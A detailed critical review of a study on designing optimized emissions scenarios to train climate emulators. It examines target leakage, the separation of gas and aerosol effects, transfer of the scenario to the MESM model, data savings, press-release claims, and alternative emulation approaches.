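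This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for black carbon. Black carbon acts just as directly in the SCM, so its effect should be about as easy to learn. Yet the baseline did much worse on it, and every search except the one aimed at the DECK reduced the average error by about 60 percent. Womack suspects that the baseline's inputs or network are poorly suited to black carbon and that changing them might narrow the gap. If so, part of the 60 percent reduction corrects for a poor emulator design and is weak evidence about the standard scenarios.

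### All five agents together

A useful emulator has to handle all agents at once. On this task, the combined search improved on the baseline in nearly every set, with a median improvement of 53 percent over all sets and 61 percent on the DECK. The optimized emulator also beat the baseline on Priority 1, the data the baseline was trained on.

The choice of targets matters much more than it did with carbon dioxide alone. The search aimed only at the DECK had a median loss of 780 percent over all sets, so its error was almost nine times the baseline's. The thesis shows the same pattern in more detail:

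| Search aimed at | Priority 1 | Priority 2 | *Global Change Outlook* | Average, including the DECK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 1 | 48% | −62% | −37% | −25% |
| Priority 2 | −202% | 54% | 32% | −1% |
| DECK | −1,921% | −292% | −227% | −446% |
| *Global Change Outlook* | −678% | −209% | 97% | −172% |
| All sets | −3% | 34% | 81% | 42% |

The DECK is such a bad target here because both of its scenarios change only carbon dioxide, which is described by five of the emulator's 25 inputs. A search aimed at the DECK does not penalize errors in how the emulator uses the other 20, so the resulting emulator can be badly wrong about their effects even if it is accurate about carbon dioxide.

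The Priority 1 row is more worrying for the method. With carbon dioxide alone, a search aimed at Priority 1 also helped on other policy scenarios. With all agents active, the same targets led to a 62 percent higher error on Priority 2, even though those scenarios extend the targets. The reassuring result without leakage therefore applies only to carbon dioxide. For the full problem, the case for the method depends on the combined search, and therefore on how it performs on scenarios outside all of its targets.

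### Telling greenhouse gases from aerosols

The DAMIP and GeoMIP scenarios test whether an emulator has learned the separate effect of each agent. Averages over policy scenarios can't show this, because the agents' emissions rise and fall together in those scenarios. In M-GHG, the greenhouse gases follow the Medium scenario while sulfur and black carbon stay constant. M-aer is the reverse. G6sulfur, the GeoMIP scenario, starts from the High scenario and adds enough sulfur to lower the temperature to that of Medium.

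GeoMIP has no consistent set of emissions for this last experiment, so the team calculated its own. It used the same technique as for the training scenarios and adjusted the sulfur emissions until the SCM followed the desired temperature curve.

For these tests, the team reports R², the coefficient of determination:

$$
R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(\hat y_t - y_t\right)^2}{\sum_t \left(y_t - \bar y\right)^2}
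$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the emulator's prediction for year $t$, $y_t$ is the SCM's temperature change, and $\bar y$ is the average of $y_t$ over the scenario. A perfect emulator scores 1. Predicting $\bar y$ every year scores 0, and anything worse is negative. The square root of $1 - R^2$ gives the typical error as a share of the temperature's standard deviation, so an R² of 0.96 still means a typical error of 20 percent of the standard deviation.

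The emulator from the combined search had a median R² between 0.96 and 1 on the DAMIP and GeoMIP scenarios. The baseline systematically overestimated the cooling from sulfur. This error hardly mattered until the sulfur injection began in G6sulfur, after which the baseline predicted too little warming.

In the earlier coal plant example, for instance, carbon dioxide caused 1.0°C of warming and sulfur caused 0.3°C of cooling, for a total of 0.7°C of warming. An emulator that assigns +1.3°C to carbon dioxide and −0.6°C to sulfur fits the training data perfectly because the total is the same. If sulfur emissions then triple while carbon dioxide stays the same, the correct temperature change is 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1°C, but the emulator predicts 1.3 − 1.8 = −0.5°C.

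An optimized scenario does not automatically solve this problem. The thesis pools the predictions for the three scenarios, fits a straight line through them and reports one R² for each emulator:

| Emulator | R² |
|---|---|
| Optimized for all sets | 0.97 |
| Optimized for DAMIP | 0.88 |
| Baseline | 0.42 |
| Optimized for Priority 1 | 0.27 |
| Optimized for GeoMIP | 0.26 |

The emulator optimized for Priority 1 did worse than the baseline, even though its training scenario was specially designed. In its target scenarios, greenhouse gases and aerosols change together, so the search could reach a low error without separating them. The emulators that did well had target scenarios in which the two change separately.

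One of Womack and colleagues' main claims is that their emulator isolates the effects of different agents without single-forcing runs. This is true of its training data, which consist of one scenario with all agents active, but the search's targets included SCM runs in which only some agents changed. The method still has a practical benefit, because these runs take almost no time on an SCM and a modelling centre would not need to repeat them on its own large model. However, it relies on the SCM getting the separate effects roughly right.

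The thesis describes DAMIP and GeoMIP as out-of-distribution tests, but the combined search used them as targets. An R² of 0.97 shows that a single scenario can contain enough information to separate greenhouse gases from aerosols, but it is weak evidence that the emulator can handle combinations of agents that the search did not include.

The designed scenario is also a reason for caution. In the paper's example, carbon dioxide and methane still follow similar curves, and so do sulfur and black carbon. The two greenhouse gases vary rapidly while the aerosols change more slowly, which probably helps the emulator separate gases from aerosols but helps less in separating carbon dioxide from methane. Carbon dioxide is also the only greenhouse gas with its own target scenarios when all agents are active. Anyone studying a policy that cuts only methane should test the emulator on that case first.

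Womack and colleagues expect the separation to be easier in a full Earth system model, which also shows where the warming or cooling occurs. This seems likely because aerosols act more locally than long-lived greenhouse gases, although a large model's natural variability would hide some of the signal.

### Scenarios that the search never used

The paper adds independent tests, which the thesis lacked. The team kept the AerChemMIP, RAMIP, RCP, SSP and ZECMIP scenarios out of every search, then tested the finished emulators on them.

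Womack and colleagues point out that in most of the held-out scenarios, the emissions of each agent stay within the range covered by training, and only the combination is new. The very high emissions pathways RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, along with ZECMIP, also have emissions beyond that range.

Two of the tests target the baseline's weakness. One AerChemMIP scenario follows the high-emissions pathway SSP3-7.0 but sharply reduces short-lived pollutants. A RAMIP scenario combines the greenhouse gases of SSP3-7.0 with the aerosols of SSP1-2.6, a pathway with low emissions. The original RAMIP experiments change aerosols region by region, which a global SCM can't represent, so the team used global averages. Its version tests an unusual ratio of greenhouse gases to aerosols, but not the effects of regional aerosol changes.

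The baseline failed on the held-out scenarios and did worst where it had to separate the effects of the agents, as in these two tests and ZECMIP. Emulators optimized for only some of the sets had similar trouble. The emulator from the combined search accurately predicted nearly the full range of temperatures. This is the best evidence from the SCM that the method trains an emulator to predict more than its targets, because neither the emulator nor the search had access to the correct temperatures for these scenarios.

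Some of these tests are more independent than others. One combines the High scenario with the aerosols from Medium. The search never used this combination, but its targets included both parts separately, and Womack and colleagues mark it as implicitly seen. The SSP3-7.0 mixtures test the same ability more strictly. Even there, the emulator mostly has to recombine effects that the targets had already separated, which is also what most users would need it to do.

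The emulator failed most clearly on ZECMIP, whose experiments test whether the planet keeps warming after carbon dioxide emissions end. The answer affects how much can still be emitted under a given temperature limit. In one experiment, emissions follow a bell-shaped curve totaling 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,700 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and then stay at zero. The emulator settled at a lower temperature than the SCM.

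The emulator from the combined search still did far better than the alternatives. In the closest comparison on these bell-shaped scenarios, its median R² was 0.73 and the other emulator's was −0.59, so its typical error was about 2.4 times smaller. But an R² of 0.73 leaves an error of about half the temperature's standard deviation, which is too large for a question that often depends on a few tenths of a degree.

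Womack and colleagues attribute the advantage to the target scenarios that include only carbon dioxide. They suspect that the remaining error comes from the emulator's limited memory of past emissions. The training scenario may also contribute. Long after emissions stop, the emulator receives a large cumulative total and moving averages close to zero. A training scenario with emissions that keep rising and falling has few such years, so the emulator has to extrapolate. Training it on a designed scenario that ends with a century or two of zero emissions would show which explanation is right.

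## Moving the optimized scenario to a larger climate model

The 1,000 rounds of a search would take roughly 40 to 80 years on an Earth system model (ESM), at two to four weeks per run. A modelling centre would therefore have to design the scenario on the simple climate model (SCM) and run only the finished version on its ESM. This is worthwhile only if the scenario also trains a good emulator of the ESM.

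Womack and colleagues tested the optimized scenario on MESM, the intermediate-complexity model. MESM couples an atmosphere with interactive chemistry to a land model and a simplified ocean that spreads temperature changes by diffusion. It is not differentiable, so the search couldn't use it directly even if it were fast enough.

### From the SCM to MESM

The procedure has four steps:

1. Recalibrate the SCM so that it imitates MESM instead of FaIR.
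2. Run the search on the recalibrated SCM, with all scenario sets as targets.
3. Run the finished emissions curve through MESM.
4. Train a new emulator on the temperatures from MESM.

Womack recalibrated the SCM in two stages, with carbon dioxide as the only agent. He first fitted the thermal response to MESM runs with prescribed carbon dioxide concentrations, such as a rise of 1 percent per year. He then fitted the carbon cycle to runs driven by emissions, comparing concentrations instead of temperatures. If he had fitted everything to temperature at once, an SCM that left too much carbon dioxide in the air could still have matched MESM's temperatures by warming too little for a given concentration.

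Unlike the SCM, MESM has natural variability, so the team averaged thirty runs per scenario for calibration, training and testing. Averaging reduces this noise by a factor of about 5.5.

The new emulator has the same inputs as before but predicts one temperature for each latitude band. In the thesis, Womack changed only the output layer, so all bands share the same hidden neurons. Each band's temperature is a different weighted sum of those neurons' outputs.

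Latitude bands near the poles cover less area than those near the equator, so the overall score weights each band by the cosine of its latitude $\phi$:

$$
\mathrm{NRMSE}_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_\phi \cos\phi \;\mathrm{NRMSE}_\phi}{\sum_\phi \cos\phi}
$$

A band at 60° counts half as much as one at the equator, and a band at 80° about a sixth as much. This weighting represents the planet as a whole but hides polar errors. If the error is 0.05 everywhere except poleward of 70°, where it is 0.20, the global score is only about 0.06. Someone who needs Arctic temperatures should look at those bands separately.

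### What the transfer assumes

An emulator's error on the targets depends on the scenario used to train it. The search uses the SCM to change the scenario step by step in directions that reduce this error. Womack assumes that the error varies with the scenario in a similar enough way in MESM for the same changes to reduce it there too.

A scenario optimized on a smaller climate model can also be optimal for a larger one, even if the two predict different temperatures. In the earlier toy case, the climate followed $y = u - 0.1u^2$, the targets were 1 and 3, and the best training point was 2.8. Suppose the larger model follows $y = u - 0.15u^2$ instead. At 3 units of emissions it warms by 1.65, while the smaller model warms by 2.1. The best training point is still 2.8, because changing the strength of the curvature shifts the best weight and the weight learned from that point by the same amount.

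The transfer goes wrong if the larger model has a feature that the smaller one lacks. Suppose the larger model warms by 0.9 per unit of emissions, with an extra jump of 1 once emissions exceed 2.9. The jump lies between the training point at 2.8 and the target at 3. An emulator trained at 2.8 therefore predicts 2.7 for that target instead of the correct 3.7, and its total squared error is 1.0. Training at 3.33 would have reduced this error to 0.1, but a search on the smaller model can't show that because the smaller model has no jump.

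The SCM can be somewhat wrong about how much the planet warms, because recalibration can correct its parameters. But it has to include the kinds of behaviour that matter in the larger model, because recalibration can't add missing processes.

### One or two scenarios against six

The MESM test covers only carbon dioxide because of practical constraints on running the model from emissions. The team trained the baseline emulator on MESM's output for the six Priority 1 scenarios. To design the optimized scenarios, they started the search from two initial guesses, constant emissions and a sine wave. They ran the search 50 times from each guess and picked the scenario that did best on the SCM. They then trained optimized emulators on each of the two chosen scenarios alone and on both together.

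Compared with the baseline, the sinusoidal scenario reduced the error by 26.8 percent on Priority 2 and 5.6 percent on the DECK. Pooling both designed scenarios reduced the Priority 2 error by 32.6 percent, so adding the second scenario removed about 8 percent of the error remaining after the first.

On MESM, the baseline remained the most accurate emulator on Priority 1, its own training data, although the optimized emulator had beaten it on that set with the SCM. The gain on Priority 2 also seems to have shrunk. With the SCM, the combined search in the thesis reduced the carbon dioxide error on Priority 2 by 46 percent. Some loss is to be expected, since the search did not use MESM's temperatures.

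The thesis reports an earlier version of the MESM test, in which the sinusoidal scenario improved on the baseline by 12.5 percent on Priority 2 and 15.6 percent on the DECK, and the pooled pair improved on it by 37.9 percent on Priority 2. All of these are gains, but those from a single scenario changed by a factor of two or more between versions, so it would be unwise to treat 26.8 percent as a precise estimate of the gain from another scenario or model.

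Womack and colleagues describe the MESM test as independent, with no information leakage. This is true of the temperatures, because neither the search nor the optimized emulator directly used MESM's temperatures for the test scenarios. But the search used the emissions in those scenarios as targets, with temperatures from an SCM that had been fitted to MESM. The test therefore shows that a designed scenario can work on a second climate model, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of scenario. The held-out tests on the SCM are better evidence about those.

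The result by latitude is more impressive because the search used only errors in global mean temperature, yet its scenarios also trained an emulator that had to make predictions for each latitude band. Womack and colleagues suggest that a scenario informative about the global response may also be informative about regional ones. This makes sense if the regions differ mainly in how they combine the same fast and slow responses.

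### Why the initial guess mattered more

Several initial guesses led to similar gains on the SCM, but on MESM starting from the sine wave generally worked better. The emulator that started from constant emissions was slightly more accurate on shorter pathways with positive emissions, such as Medium and Low. It had trouble with pathways that overshoot, such as H-ext-OS, where emissions fall sharply after 2100 and reach net zero in 2160. This emulator's results on the DECK were mixed.

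Womack and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the finished scenarios. The sinusoidal scenario has long periods of falling and net-negative emissions, so the emulator gets more data on what happens when warming slows or reverses. Its swings last a century or more, which probably helps the emulator learn the slow response of the deep ocean. The scenario that began as constant emissions has higher emissions overall and a shorter net-negative period.

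The earlier finding that many scenarios are equally good applies to the SCM, but the same scenarios can differ a lot on a larger model. A search on the SCM gives no basis for choosing among them. A centre could reduce the risk of choosing a poor one by running several candidates through an intermediate-complexity model first and using only the best one on its ESM.

### The failure on Current Trends

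The emulator trained on both designed scenarios almost always did better than either emulator trained on one. The exception was Current Trends, the pathway from MIT's *Global Change Outlook* that assumes present climate measures continue. On that pathway, the emulator trained on both did worse than the average of the other two. This weakness matters because many users would want to start with this kind of pathway.

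Womack and colleagues call this destructive interference. One training scenario is much warmer than the other and triggers different feedbacks. They think the emulator probably averages the two and produces an unphysical intermediate state.

Averaging alone can't be the whole explanation, however. If $a$ and $b$ are the predictions of the two separate emulators, the error of their average can never exceed the average of their errors:

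$$
\mathrm{RMSE}\!\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(a)+\mathrm{RMSE}(b)}{2}
$$

For example, if one emulator is 0.1°C too warm and the other 0.3°C too warm, their average is 0.2°C too warm. If one is too warm and the other too cold, the errors partly cancel. If the pooled network does worse than this, it must have learned something other than the midpoint between the two.

This could happen in at least two ways. Pooling changes the scaling of the inputs. The network also has to fit twice as much data with the same small hidden layer, and improving the fit in one scenario may introduce an error that is harmless in the other. A simple check is to train the two emulators separately and average their predictions. By the formula above, this can't do worse on Current Trends than the two emulators do on average, though elsewhere it might lose some of the gains from pooling.

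Womack and colleagues propose giving the scenarios different weights or, preferably, optimizing them jointly. Each of the two pooled scenarios was optimized as if it would be the only training data, so each is designed to cover everything. A joint search would train one emulator on both scenarios and adjust both to reduce its error. One scenario could then mainly cover fast changes and the other slow ones, and the search would penalize any interference between them on the targets.

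A variant borrows from boosting, a machine-learning technique that builds models in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The algorithm would keep the first scenario fixed and design a second to supply what the first lacks. This would suit a centre that has already run one designed scenario and has time to run another.

### Where the two models disagree

After recalibration, the SCM stays within about 0.1°C of MESM on pathways where temperature keeps rising, and within about 0.2°C on pathways with little warming. The gap reaches 2.5°C in scenarios that warm by more than 5°C and then level off or cool, because the SCM cools while the warming persists in MESM.

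These errors affect only the design of the scenario, not the emulator's training data, because MESM supplies the temperatures in the last step. For a target with high emissions followed by deep cuts, the search looks for emissions that train an emulator to predict cooling, although the emulator of MESM must predict persistent warmth. The finished scenario may therefore devote many years to features that matter little in MESM, leaving too few for the features that matter more.

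The calibration runs may be part of the cause. In these runs, carbon dioxide rises by 1 percent per year, quadrupling in about 140 years, so they contain little information about what happens over several centuries after emissions fall. If this is part of the cause, the SCM has the same problem as an emulator trained on steady growth, and adding a long overshoot run to its calibration would help. The SCM may also have too few slow processes to imitate MESM, whatever its parameters are.

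A modeller can also use the designed scenario to improve the SCM. After running the scenario in MESM, they can recalibrate the SCM on the new temperatures and repeat the search to get a scenario that fits MESM better. Each repetition requires another set of runs of the larger model, which is feasible for an intermediate-complexity model like MESM but much less so for an ESM.

### What a full Earth system model would add

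Nobody has run one of these scenarios through an ESM, and the first difficulty is the emissions themselves. In the sinusoidal scenario, they range from about −46 to 146 Gt of carbon dioxide per year. The peak is more than three and a half times today's emissions of about 40 Gt, and the lowest point would require removing carbon dioxide faster than the world now emits it. The other scenario is a little milder, at −21 to 121 Gt.

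Modellers tune ESMs to conditions much closer to the present, and even there the results are not always good. Balaji (2026) notes in *The calibration deficit* that the latest ESMs generally reproduce historical warming less faithfully than the previous generation did. He suspects that calibration techniques have not kept up with the models' growing complexity. A scenario far beyond the historical range may crash the model or, worse, produce plausible-looking output from simulated processes that no longer work properly.

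An emulator would learn such faults. Because all its predictions come from the same weights, unrealistic behaviour at extreme emissions could also distort its predictions for moderate ones. Womack and colleagues also see a benefit in these runs, since they could reveal where a model's assumptions fail. That would help the model's developers, but runs in which the model fails would still be bad training data for an emulator.

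Limiting emissions would be a sensible precaution in the search, which now has almost no constraints apart from an adjustable smoothness setting. Since so many scenarios do about equally well on the SCM, it may be possible to keep emissions between, say, −10 and 80 Gt without losing much accuracy. A centre could test this on the SCM and MESM before running its ESM.

The ESM must also accept emissions as input. Many past experiments prescribed concentrations instead, which bypasses the model's carbon cycle. Van Vuuren and colleagues want centres to run most of the new CMIP7 scenarios from emissions if possible, so more ESMs should soon accept them. Those runs would also provide data for recalibrating the SCM's carbon cycle.

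The modeller must also decide where emissions occur, because the search produces only one global total per year for each agent and an ESM requires their locations as input. Location hardly matters for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, but it matters a great deal for sulfur, which cools mainly the regions near and downwind of its sources. If the modeller just scales today's map of sulfur emissions up and down, the emulator gets no data on what happens when emissions move from one continent to another. The designed scenarios also omit land use, so the modeller would have to hold it constant or take it from a standard pathway.

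The method's most useful result is probably that it can separate greenhouse gases from aerosols, but the evidence for this comes only from the SCM, because the MESM test had only one forcing agent.

Regional detail adds two difficulties. The first is noise. A typical ESM ensemble has about five runs instead of thirty, so its average has about 2.4 times as much noise even if the models are equally variable. A single grid cell also fluctuates more than the average around a circle of latitude. The second is local behaviour that global temperature doesn't capture, such as the loss of sea ice or a shift in ocean currents. Searching with an SCM can't produce a scenario designed to reveal processes that the SCM lacks.

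Rainfall is noisier than temperature and depends on more than warming. Extra carbon dioxide slightly reduces global rainfall at first, by changing how the atmosphere loses heat, and the warming that follows then increases it. A scenario that is good for learning temperature may be poor for learning how these two effects combine.

### Larger differentiable models and a shared test

Womack and colleagues propose running the existing designed scenarios through a full ESM and comparing the resulting emulator with one trained on standard pathways. At the same time, they propose moving the search to a differentiable model with more physics than the SCM. They suggest using JCM, the atmosphere model by Davenport and colleagues, to find out how the best scenario changes when the emulator also has to predict variables such as rainfall.

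JCM would fill only part of the gap, because it lacks the slow ocean response that a training scenario has to reveal. It would need at least a simple ocean and a carbon cycle for searches that cover centuries. It is also slower than the SCM, so 1,000 rounds would take far more computing.

Differentiable ocean models are becoming available faster than expected. Gavin reports that Koldunov and colleagues used AI agents to translate a full ocean model into JAX, the library used by both JCM and the team's SCM. The translation made automatic differentiation possible without compromising the physics. Until recently, moving a climate model out of Fortran took years and cost millions of dollars. Another project, DJ4Earth, provides a framework for automatic differentiation in Earth system modelling. An article from the University of Texas at Austin presents it mainly as a calibration tool for reducing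 persistent differences between simulated and observed quantities such as sea-surface temperature.

Even with a fully differentiable ESM, a search with 1,000 complete simulations would take too much computation. Womack and colleagues suggest using the gradients within a single simulation, training the emulator as the simulation runs and choosing the next emissions to reduce the emulator's error the most. This approach would also respond to the ESM's actual behaviour, whereas a scenario designed on an SCM is fixed before the ESM starts. However, the algorithm could no longer revise the emissions for earlier years.

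The team wants a formal intercomparison project for emulator development that goes beyond the protocol of FastMIP, a pilot experiment with spatial emulators. If several centres ran the same designed scenario, emulator builders could learn whether it works for ESMs that warm at different rates or whether each model needs its own scenario. A common scenario would be far easier to organize, but the results on MESM suggest that at least some tailoring will help.

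## Counting the data saved and comparing other ways to save it

Replacing six scenarios with one cuts the number of scenarios by five-sixths, but the computing a modelling centre needs depends on the number of simulated years. The designed scenario is long, and the curves plotted in Womack's thesis run past year 600. Two of the six standard scenarios, High and Very Low, continue to 2500, and the other four stop in 2100.

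### From scenarios to simulated years

These estimates are rough and do not come from the paper. They assume that every scenario starts in 1850 and that the designed one ends in 2500. The baseline emulator then trains on two series of 650 years and four of 250, or 2,300 years in total. The optimized emulator trains on 650 years, or 28 percent as much. If every scenario started in 1750 instead, the share would be 26 percent.

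The saving in computing is smaller because the standard scenarios share the same history. A centre simulates 1850 to about 2020 once and then runs each future from there. That takes 170 years of history, two extensions of 480 years each and four futures of 80 years each, or 1,450 simulated years in all.

| What is counted | Six standard scenarios | One designed scenario | Designed as a share of standard |
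|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| Years of training data | 2,300 | 650 | 28% |
| Years the climate model has to simulate | 1,450 | 650 | 45% |
| The same, if all six standard scenarios stop in 2100 | 650 | 650 | 100% |

The last row leaves out both extensions, which the MIT team included in its baseline. A centre short of computing time might well skip them, and one designed scenario would then take as much of it as the whole standard set.

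In the MESM test, training on two designed scenarios gave the largest gain on Priority 2. Together they take 1,300 simulated years, or 90 percent of the standard set's 1,450. Using the pair therefore gives a better emulator for about the same computing, but saves little data.

The method doesn't necessarily reduce elapsed time, because a model has to compute the years of one run in order but can compute separate runs at the same time. At 10 to 20 simulated years per day, 650 years take 33 to 65 days. The extended High scenario is just as long when counted from 1850, so a centre with enough processors would finish all six standard scenarios at about the same time as the designed one. Zewe writes that the technique "significantly cuts production time", which is true if the centre is short of processors, but not if it can run all the scenarios at once.

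### Ensembles, searches and calibration runs

With five runs per scenario, the totals are 3,250 and 7,250 years. The share stays at 45 percent only if both emulators need the same number of runs, and they may not. Fitting an emulator averages out some of the noise in its training data, and it averages out more when there are more years of data. Other things being equal, an emulator trained on 650 years has about 1.5 times as much error from noise as one trained on 1,450 years.

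The designed scenario has to make up for this with larger temperature swings and inputs that vary more independently. It may well do so, because correlated inputs amplify noise so much. But the SCM has no noise and the MESM test averaged thirty runs, so neither experiment shows how the two emulators compare when trained on a typical ensemble of five runs.

The search itself adds almost nothing to the total compute. At 1,000 rounds per search, 50 searches from each of two initial guesses simulate about 65 million years on the SCM. But the SCM needs so little compute per simulated year that a laptop was enough for all the emulator training in the thesis.

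Calibrating the SCM to a larger model also requires output from that model, which is easy to overlook when counting the data saved. For an ESM, the DECK already supplies some of this output.

Calibration is harder with all five agents active. To fit the SCM to an ESM's response to sulfur, a centre needs ESM runs that show the effect of sulfur, most obviously single-forcing runs. A centre that wants a scenario tailored to its own ESM may therefore need some of the runs that the emulator can do without. It could instead use a scenario designed on the standard SCM, but nobody knows how much accuracy would be lost.

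### What the designed scenario adds to the standard set

The savings calculated so far depend on the designed scenario replacing the standard ones. In practice, centres will run the standard scenarios anyway, because policymakers and other researchers want them. An emulator builder can download those six sets of results without any new simulation, whereas the designed scenario requires an extra 650 simulated years. A centre could use the same computing time to run about eight additional plausible futures from 2020 to 2100.

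Womack and colleagues argue for the designed scenario. They conclude in their abstract that a few "dynamically rich scenarios" provide more marginal value for emulation than a longer list of traditional pathways, and they suggest that centres reallocate resources accordingly.

Their results point in this direction, but comparing one designed scenario with six standard ones does not measure marginal value. Measuring it would require training one emulator on the standard six plus one designed scenario, and another on the standard six plus several more standard ones. Both are easy to try on the SCM and feasible on MESM. The result is not obvious, because the two designed scenarios interfered with each other on Current Trends, so a designed scenario might also interfere with the standard ones.

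Womack and colleagues also leave to future work how many scenarios to run for a given total of simulated years, and what length and shape they should have. They note that the best scenario for a centre that can run only one may not be among the best two or three for a centre that can run more. Two 325-year runs done in parallel would finish in half the time of one 650-year run, and each could cover different behaviour. But under constant forcing, an ocean region with a response time of 280 years gets only 69 percent of the way to its final temperature in 325 years, compared with 90 percent in 650.

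### The press release beside the paper

Zewe's article for MIT News is mostly accurate, but several of its statements go further than the experiments. It says that a user "would only need to run that model once" instead of six or eight times, where "that model" is a full ESM. The experiments have not shown this, and "once" would have to mean one scenario, since noise makes several runs of that scenario advisable. The article also says the team tested how well its emulator reproduces "that ESM", but the test used the simple climate model. Readers could easily conclude that the team has already tested the emulator on a full ESM.

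Emulators can be built to predict temperature or sea level, and the article mentions both, but the MIT team's emulators predict only temperature. Sea level would be harder to predict, because the ocean keeps expanding and ice sheets keep melting for centuries after the surface temperature levels off.

According to Zewe, an emulator trained this way can capture local policies that cut one pollutant while other emissions keep rising, and the traditional emulators in the study could not. The tests included such combinations only as global totals, so they do not show what happens in India when it cleans up its power plants. The "traditional emulators" were the same sixteen-neuron network trained on other scenarios, not established products that other groups use.

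The evidence for the word "trustworthy" comes mainly from the scenarios that the team kept out of every search. The results on those scenarios are good, except for temperatures long after emissions stop, but the SCM produced both the training data and the answers used to check the results.

The paper's significance statement is loosely worded where it says that tailored scenarios would let people explore future pathways "at a fraction of the cost". Most of that saving comes from using an emulator at all. The baseline emulator also runs in seconds, so the designed scenario improves accuracy rather than speed.

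### Whether the scenario needs optimizing

Womack and colleagues tested whether optimizing the training data helps, or whether any curve with plenty of ups and downs would work as well. They compared the optimized emulators with the best emulator trained on a varied but unoptimized synthetic dataset. The optimized emulators did better in every configuration except the DECK, both with and without information leakage.

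Using the best unoptimized emulator makes this a fairly demanding test and good evidence that the search improves accuracy. But the search may not be needed to save data. With carbon dioxide alone, the bell-shaped initial guess performed about as well as the six standard scenarios before any adjustment, so a modeller who only wants to equal the baseline with one scenario may be able to draw that scenario by hand.

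Several agents are harder to handle because their emissions have to vary independently. One simple design varies each agent's emissions as a sine wave with its own period. Over 600 years, waves with periods of 200, 150, 120, 100 and 75 years all complete a whole number of cycles, so the correlation between any two of them is exactly zero. The cumulative totals would still rise together if average emissions are well above zero, which is a weakness if the emulator uses totals as inputs.

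A sine-wave design like this would be hard to improve on if the climate were linear. The search has an advantage where effects depend on what came before, as with carbon dioxide, and it can focus on the futures the user has chosen as targets. A centre without a differentiable SCM could reasonably try the sine waves first.

Engineers call this approach system identification. They feed a system signals that vary in known and different ways, then work out each signal's effect from the output. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues applied it to a full climate model in *Simultaneous fully dynamic characterization of multiple input-output relationships in climate models* (2017). They slightly varied the heating of 22 ocean regions within a single simulation and estimated how clouds and evaporation responded to the heating of each region. The responses resembled those from conventional step experiments,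 which need a separate run for every region.

Their signals were kept small so that the climate would stay close to a steady state. That simplifies the analysis and avoids crashing the model, but small signals take longer to detect in noise and provide little information about a climate that is 4°C warmer. The MIT scenarios produce a strong signal, but their emissions are so extreme that an ESM may not handle them.

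### Cheaper runs and existing runs

Some alternatives need fewer new ESM runs than a designed scenario, or none. The table again counts simulated years for one ensemble member.

| Route | New ESM years | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One designed scenario | 650 | Nobody has tried it on an ESM |
| One run to 2100 with only greenhouse gases changing | 250 | Does not separate one gas from another |
| One run to 2100 for each of five agents | 1,250 | Misses interactions between agents |
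| Abrupt quadrupling from the DECK | None | Covers only carbon dioxide |
| Recombining existing runs | None | Cannot go beyond what those runs contain |

The greenhouse-gas run is a strong alternative. Subtracting it from an ordinary run of the same scenario leaves the effect of the aerosols, as long as the two effects add up. This needs well under half as much simulation as the designed scenario and addresses the baseline's worst failure. Some centres will produce such runs for DAMIP anyway. However, the subtraction increases the noise by about 40 percent, because both runs contribute noise.

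Since at least 2000, several groups have built emulators from runs with only some agents active. Womack and colleagues say they are the first to show explicitly that an emulator can learn both the separate and combined effects of agents from one scenario. The designed scenario does not necessarily require more simulation as agents are added, whereas giving each agent its own run does. Its advantage should therefore be greatest when many agents need to be separated, although there is still little evidence that it can separate individual gases.

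For carbon dioxide alone, the abrupt quadrupling may be the better choice. In the box-model tests, modal fitting did well after training on a sudden jump, and noise hardly changed its errors. A centre deciding whether to run 650 years of simulation would learn more from a comparison with a response-function emulator of this kind, trained on the DECK, than from the comparison with the baseline, because the DECK data require no extra runs.

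*STITCHES* (Snyder et al., 2024) describes software that needs no training. The software cuts a new scenario's global temperature curve into short windows, searches an archive of ESM runs for windows with a similar temperature and rate of change, and joins the matches into a new series. The user gets real ESM output, including natural variability and every variable the model saved, such as rainfall and wind. The MIT emulator provides only a smooth temperature curve.

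STITCHES can only reuse climates that some ESM has already simulated, so it has no match for a scenario hotter than anything in the archive. Matching on global temperature also ignores other differences between climates, such as the amount of sulfur or how long the deep ocean has had to warm. The rate of temperature change helps to distinguish warming from cooling, but only if the archive contains enough runs that cool.

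Ordinary training runs can sometimes be enough for unusual scenarios too. Farley et al. (2026) trained CIDER, an emulator for stratospheric aerosol geoengineering, on existing simulations in which the injections are balanced and coordinated. They then ran the same climate model on a new scenario in which several actors inject aerosols without coordination, and CIDER closely reproduced the model's results.

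The MIT method has not yet been tested this way, on an unfamiliar scenario with its predictions compared against a full ESM. CIDER passed this test without training on an optimized scenario. One new scenario and one climate model are limited evidence, and CIDER handles a narrower problem than the MIT emulator. Still, its success suggests that the right emulator can learn more from conventional runs than the MIT baseline did.

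### Choosing years for regional detail

Researchers face a similar limit on computing when they add regional detail. A downscaling model takes the coarse output of a climate model and predicts the corresponding fine-scale weather, for example over individual mountain ranges. To train one, researchers need high-resolution simulations, which take a lot of computing, but only for some years.

*Temporal Coverage over Density* (2026) compares three ways of choosing those years, using a large ensemble of one ESM over the western United States. With the same number of training years, a continuous block from the past did worse than a mix of years from the beginning and end of the simulation. Years spread across the whole period did best overall. The study concludes that a broad sample of climate states matters more than an unbroken series.

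This supports, with ESM data, the idea that variety can matter more than volume. But the saving is easier to obtain for downscaling, because a downscaling model matches coarse and fine weather at the same moment, so a researcher can pick 2035 and 2080 and skip the years between them. An emulator that works from emissions has to learn delayed effects, and an ESM cannot simulate 2080 without first simulating the years before it. A centre could combine the two methods by running one designed scenario at coarse resolution and then simulating only selected years in detail.

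### Where better training data would matter

Existing emulators may already be accurate enough for many users. Three members of the MIT team also worked on *Evidence that end-of-century emulation errors under overshoot remain largely within internal variability* (Bouabid, Womack and colleagues, 2026), which tested an emulator that predicts local climate from global mean temperature alone. The study compared the emulator's predictions of average temperature, daily maximum temperature and rainfall at the end of the century with ten runs of an ESM for an aggressive overshoot scenario.

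Internal variability largely outweighed the emulator's biases in 99 percent of land regions. This is surprising because the emulator cannot represent local changes that persist after global temperature falls. But it fits the earlier box-model argument that land responds within a few years and the delayed warming is mostly in the ocean.

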